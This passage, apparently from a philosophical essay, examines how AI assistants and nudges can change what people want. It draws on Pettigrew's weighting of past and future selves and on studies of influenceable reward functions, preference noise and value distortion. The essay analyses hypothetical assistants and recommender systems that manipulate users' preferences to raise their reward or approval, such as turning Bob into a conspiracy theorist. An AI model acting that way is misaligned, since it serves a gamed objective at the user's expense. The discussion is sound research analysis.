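| Happy parent: self after adopting | 4 | 128 |
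| Unhappy parent: present self | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent: self after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so he would approve of the nudge at both times. But he would exchange a life he values at 120 for one he values at 12.

### Pettigrew's replacement test

Pettigrew also evaluates a nudge both before and after it happens, but uses a different test. A nudge is legitimate if the weighted average of the person's past, present and future utilities favours it at both times, using the weights the person gives those selves at each time. Suppose that before the nudge, the unhappy parent gives his present self three-quarters of the weight. Adopting then scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 and staying childless scores 120, so the test correctly rejects the nudge.

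For the happy parent, adopting scores 38 (0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128) and staying childless scores 12. After adopting, he will presumably give most weight to his values as a parent, so he will still approve of adopting. Pettigrew therefore concludes that the government may nudge him to adopt, although he introduced this case as one in which the nudge seemed wrong.

The result hardly depends on the weights. If the present self gets weight w, adopting scores 128 − 120w, which is more than 12 unless w is above about 0.97. The result depends mainly on the 128, which is how much he would value parenthood if the nudge succeeded. If he would come to value it at only 20, adopting would score 11 and the nudge would fail the test. So the more intensely a nudge made people love the result, the more easily a government could justify it, which is close to the fault that Paul and Sunstein found in the original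 test. Pettigrew allows, but doesn't require, a person to resist this by giving very little weight to selves whose values seem alien.

Officials also need to know how much weight a person gives to each of his selves. Pettigrew suggests that they could learn this from what people say and how they have chosen in the past. He points out that ordinary pension policy already requires such knowledge. Someone who pays £140 a month into a pension may decline to raise it to £200 because he cares little about his retired self. Whether a nudge would serve his ends depends on how much weight he gives that self. Officials may think it irrational to discount the future so heavily. If the saver has considered the arguments and disagrees, Pettigrew thinks officials should nearly always go by the saver's view.

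Many people have never settled on any weights. Pettigrew thinks a nudge can still be legitimate if officials have strong evidence that the person would have chosen weights that favour it. Without such evidence, he thinks the nudge is wrong because a government shouldn't have the power to shape what its citizens want, just as it shouldn't put party propaganda in schools. He doesn't base this objection on autonomy, because on one common account, people are autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them, and the happy parent could do that.

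This reason is more convincing than the averaging and doesn't depend on it. If Aneri's friends talked her into joining the police, the effect on her values might be the same, but her friends would not have the government's power over everybody else's values. Pettigrew extends the concern to anyone with great power over a person's life. But if the concern is about power, it is unclear why it should disappear whenever the average favours the government, as it does for the happy parent.

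### Assistants that can change what they are meant to satisfy

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant is in a similar position to the young Russian's wife, except that it may have influenced the later request. In a second version, its developers have trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

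Engineers often model such a system as a Markov decision process. Each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can affect:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

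This is the probability that the world will move to state s′ and the person to state of mind θ′, given that they are now in s and θ and the assistant takes action a. Each θ has its own reward function, so a single action can have several scores, like a column in an attitude grid. If no policy is best under all of these functions, somebody has to decide which one to use to score each step.

Others had already tried to relax the assumption of fixed preferences, but this model allows the possible rules to be compared in the same terms. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, four of which closely match answers philosophers have given for individuals. The last column shows how they apply to Aneri's grid.

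| Rule | Whose preferences score each step | Closest answer for individuals | What it implies for Aneri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | the self at the start | preferences before the change | steer her to conservation |
| Final reward | the self at the end | preferences after the change | steer her to the police |
| Real-time reward | the self present at that step | the diagonal view, applied to periods | steer her to the police if the career is long enough |
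| Unambiguous desirability | every self she could become | agreement of all the selves | leave her alone |

For the third row, suppose the grid's numbers are yearly scores and Aneri's values change after her first year of training. Over n years, police work scores a total of 2 + 7(n − 1) and conservation scores 6n, so police work has the higher total from the sixth year on.

The real-time rule can reward a system for changing what a person wants, even though it judges each moment by the preferences the person has at the time. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The original Bob scores each recommendation at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at 100. Converting him therefore scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, so the total is positive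 by the third step. Under the final-reward rule, the total is positive from the first step, because that rule also scores the step that converted Bob by his new preferences.

Under the initial-reward rule, the system would leave the original Bob alone. But if it first learned his preferences after he became a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one and would draw him back if he began to lose interest. The rule also doesn't reliably prevent change. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step at −10.

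The fourth rule permits a policy only if every self the person could become would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that can't be improved for any self without making things worse for another. The rule forbids converting Bob, but it often forbids every other intervention too, because it gives a veto even to selves that would exist only if the system did something terrible. Bricker's complaint that the people one might have been are a shabby lot also applies here.

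Real systems can have these incentives too. Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time rule to recommender systems that maximize engagement, and the final-reward rule to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. Making a system plan only one step ahead removes some opportunities for manipulation but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets attention immediately but loses trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead would account for that loss.

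Weighted averages like Pettigrew's are not among the eight rules, but they would face the same problem whenever they give some weight to a self that the system creates and that self approves strongly enough. Coherent extrapolated volition is the comparison's example of choosing one privileged set of preferences, an approach that leaves open how to identify the right set.

Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they would change, so more data wouldn't solve their problem. They also point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. Suppose the system recommends classical music instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hates the first concert but loves all the later ones. The numbers could be the same, yet many people would be glad that the system persisted.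 Anyone who objects only to the first version must rely on something besides how strongly Bob feels before and after he changes, such as whether the theories are true or how the system won him over.

### What measurements and simulations add

Preferences can also shift without a transforming event. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The 404 people included in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

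On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time. They were less consistent about pairs that involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. AI models predicted choices less accurately for people whose answers were less stable. For one type of model trained separately on each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

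Some participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired, in which case their earlier answers are probably a better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. Asking for reasons would help separate real changes of mind from noise, but it would help less with Aneri, whose values really change and who could give reasons for her preferences both before and after the change.

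AI assistants could hold people to what they used to want, which is the opposite danger to manipulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) examines this danger by simulating 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. The simulation uses no data from real people. Each simulated person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. Experience pulls people towards a set of values that is optimal for society and moves over time. Friends pull them towards their friends' average values, and their assistant pulls them towards its model of them, which it builds from their past values.

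In the simplest version, there is one person and the optimum moves at a constant speed. The person's values then settle at a fixed number of steps behind it:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. With the study's default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the person lags 40 steps behind. The lag would be 20 steps without the assistant's pull, or 25 steps if the pull remained but the assistant updated its model four times as fast.

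A sudden change in society can cause a longer delay. In one simulation, people recovered quickly from a large shock if their assistants pulled on them weakly, but stayed far from the new optimum if the pull was strong. Those with a strong pull also kept using their assistants heavily, because use depended on how well an assistant's model matched the person, and the model and the person had fallen behind together.

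Tomašev and colleagues connect their result to Pettigrew's theory by saying that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. That description is fair, but the simulation can't show that future selves deserve weight, because it defines how well people do by how closely their values fit society's optimum. Someone who kept resisting an oppressive government while everyone else adapted would count as doing badly. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be morally necessary and say that they make no ethical prescriptions.

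The proposed remedies raise the same question. One is to update the assistant's model faster, which brings it closer to the person's present values but still gives no weight to future ones. Another is to weaken the assistant's influence when a person's values are far from the optimum, but the assistant would then need to know which values the person ought to be moving towards.

### Judging how the change comes about

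If neither the earlier nor the later preferences can show whether an influence was acceptable, it may help to look at the process. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes several limits on what a system may do to a person's preferences. One limits how far those preferences may diverge from how they would develop under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The distance may never exceed a fixed maximum, and its sum over time may not exceed a fixed budget. Another limit requires that the person not be too dissatisfied, at the end of the period, with how things went. The system must also not make the person's relevant factual beliefs less accurate.

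The requirement of final satisfaction is similar to Thaler and Sunstein's test, so a system could meet it by causing the person to approve. The limits on distance restrict this, but they restrict good and bad changes alike. Bob's love of concerts might use up as much of the allowed distance as his conversion to conspiracy theories.

Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum distance to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences end up from the baseline. Suppose a system moves someone's preferences 0.1 further from the baseline each year and the maximum is 1. The system would have to stop after ten years, however gradual and welcome the change had been. A limit on each year's movement would fit their purpose better but would permit the slow drifting that Ullmann-Margalit describes.

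Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for judging an educational system might be a human tutor instead of no teaching at all. They accept that no intervention would be a poor baseline where people's preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since it would protect preferences those people might be better off losing. Choosing a baseline therefore requires a moral judgement about which influences on a person are acceptable to begin with.

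Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, look instead at whether people still make their own judgements. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. A conversation gets the lowest rating for risk of distorted value judgements if the assistant helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. The rating is moderate if the user regularly asks the assistant to rule on right and wrong, such as whether they are a good person, and severe if the user systematically hands over their moral judgement.

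The researchers rated fewer than one conversation in a thousand as having a severe risk of distorted value judgements. They also rated the risks of distorted beliefs and of actions that don't fit the user's values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three. These figures measure risk, not actual changes in values, which a single conversation seldom reveals. The researchers found users who had sent personal messages drafted by the assistant and later regretted them as not really their own. They found no actual cases of distorted value judgement, but note that they could have missed many.

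In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least a moderate risk received more approval than average. This supports the concern that approval is a poor guide to whether an influence was legitimate, though these users were rating a recent conversation rather than looking back after their lives had changed.

The criteria could distinguish two ways in which Aneri might come to value conformity. She might talk through with an assistant what she admires in good police officers and reach her own conclusion, or she might ask it what to value and adopt the answer. This difference seems important, and recognizing it doesn't require deciding whether conformity is better than self-direction. But Sharma and colleagues define a value judgement as distorted when it is inauthentic to the person's own values, by which they mean deep principles that hold across situations. When those principles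 are changing, the definition doesn't settle which ones are the person's own. Aneri's approval of conformity would fit her principles as an officer but conflict with those she held as a recruit.

### Whether AI advice can make the choice rational

An assistant might avoid these problems by only giving advice. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that even then it can't make a transformative choice rational. He thinks AI can help with ordinary choices by finding options and estimating how likely their outcomes are. When two options are on a par, it can help a person commit to one and so create new reasons for it, much as Chang describes. But he holds that in a transformative choice, people can't know by themselves which option has the highest expected value, and AI can't tell them. Even an ideal system that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist would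 often lack the data needed to predict how much someone will value an outcome.

This seems too pessimistic about prediction. Pettigrew's prospective parent could form reasonable credences from a survey of other parents, and a system with detailed records of many people like him could presumably do better. Villiger himself requires only justified beliefs about each outcome's value, and he allows some uncertainty and error. His conclusion still holds for Aneri, but for a different reason: she could have a perfect prediction and still not know how much each self's preferences should count.

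Villiger also notes, following the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, that a system can make its predictions of people's preferences more accurate by changing those preferences. If a streaming service keeps recommending a type of film that someone only moderately enjoys, he may come to like it more, because repeated exposure tends to increase liking. An assistant could do the same to Aneri. If it predicted that she would be happy in the police and then spent a year showing her stories about contented officers, the prediction might come true, but that wouldn't show that the advice had been good.
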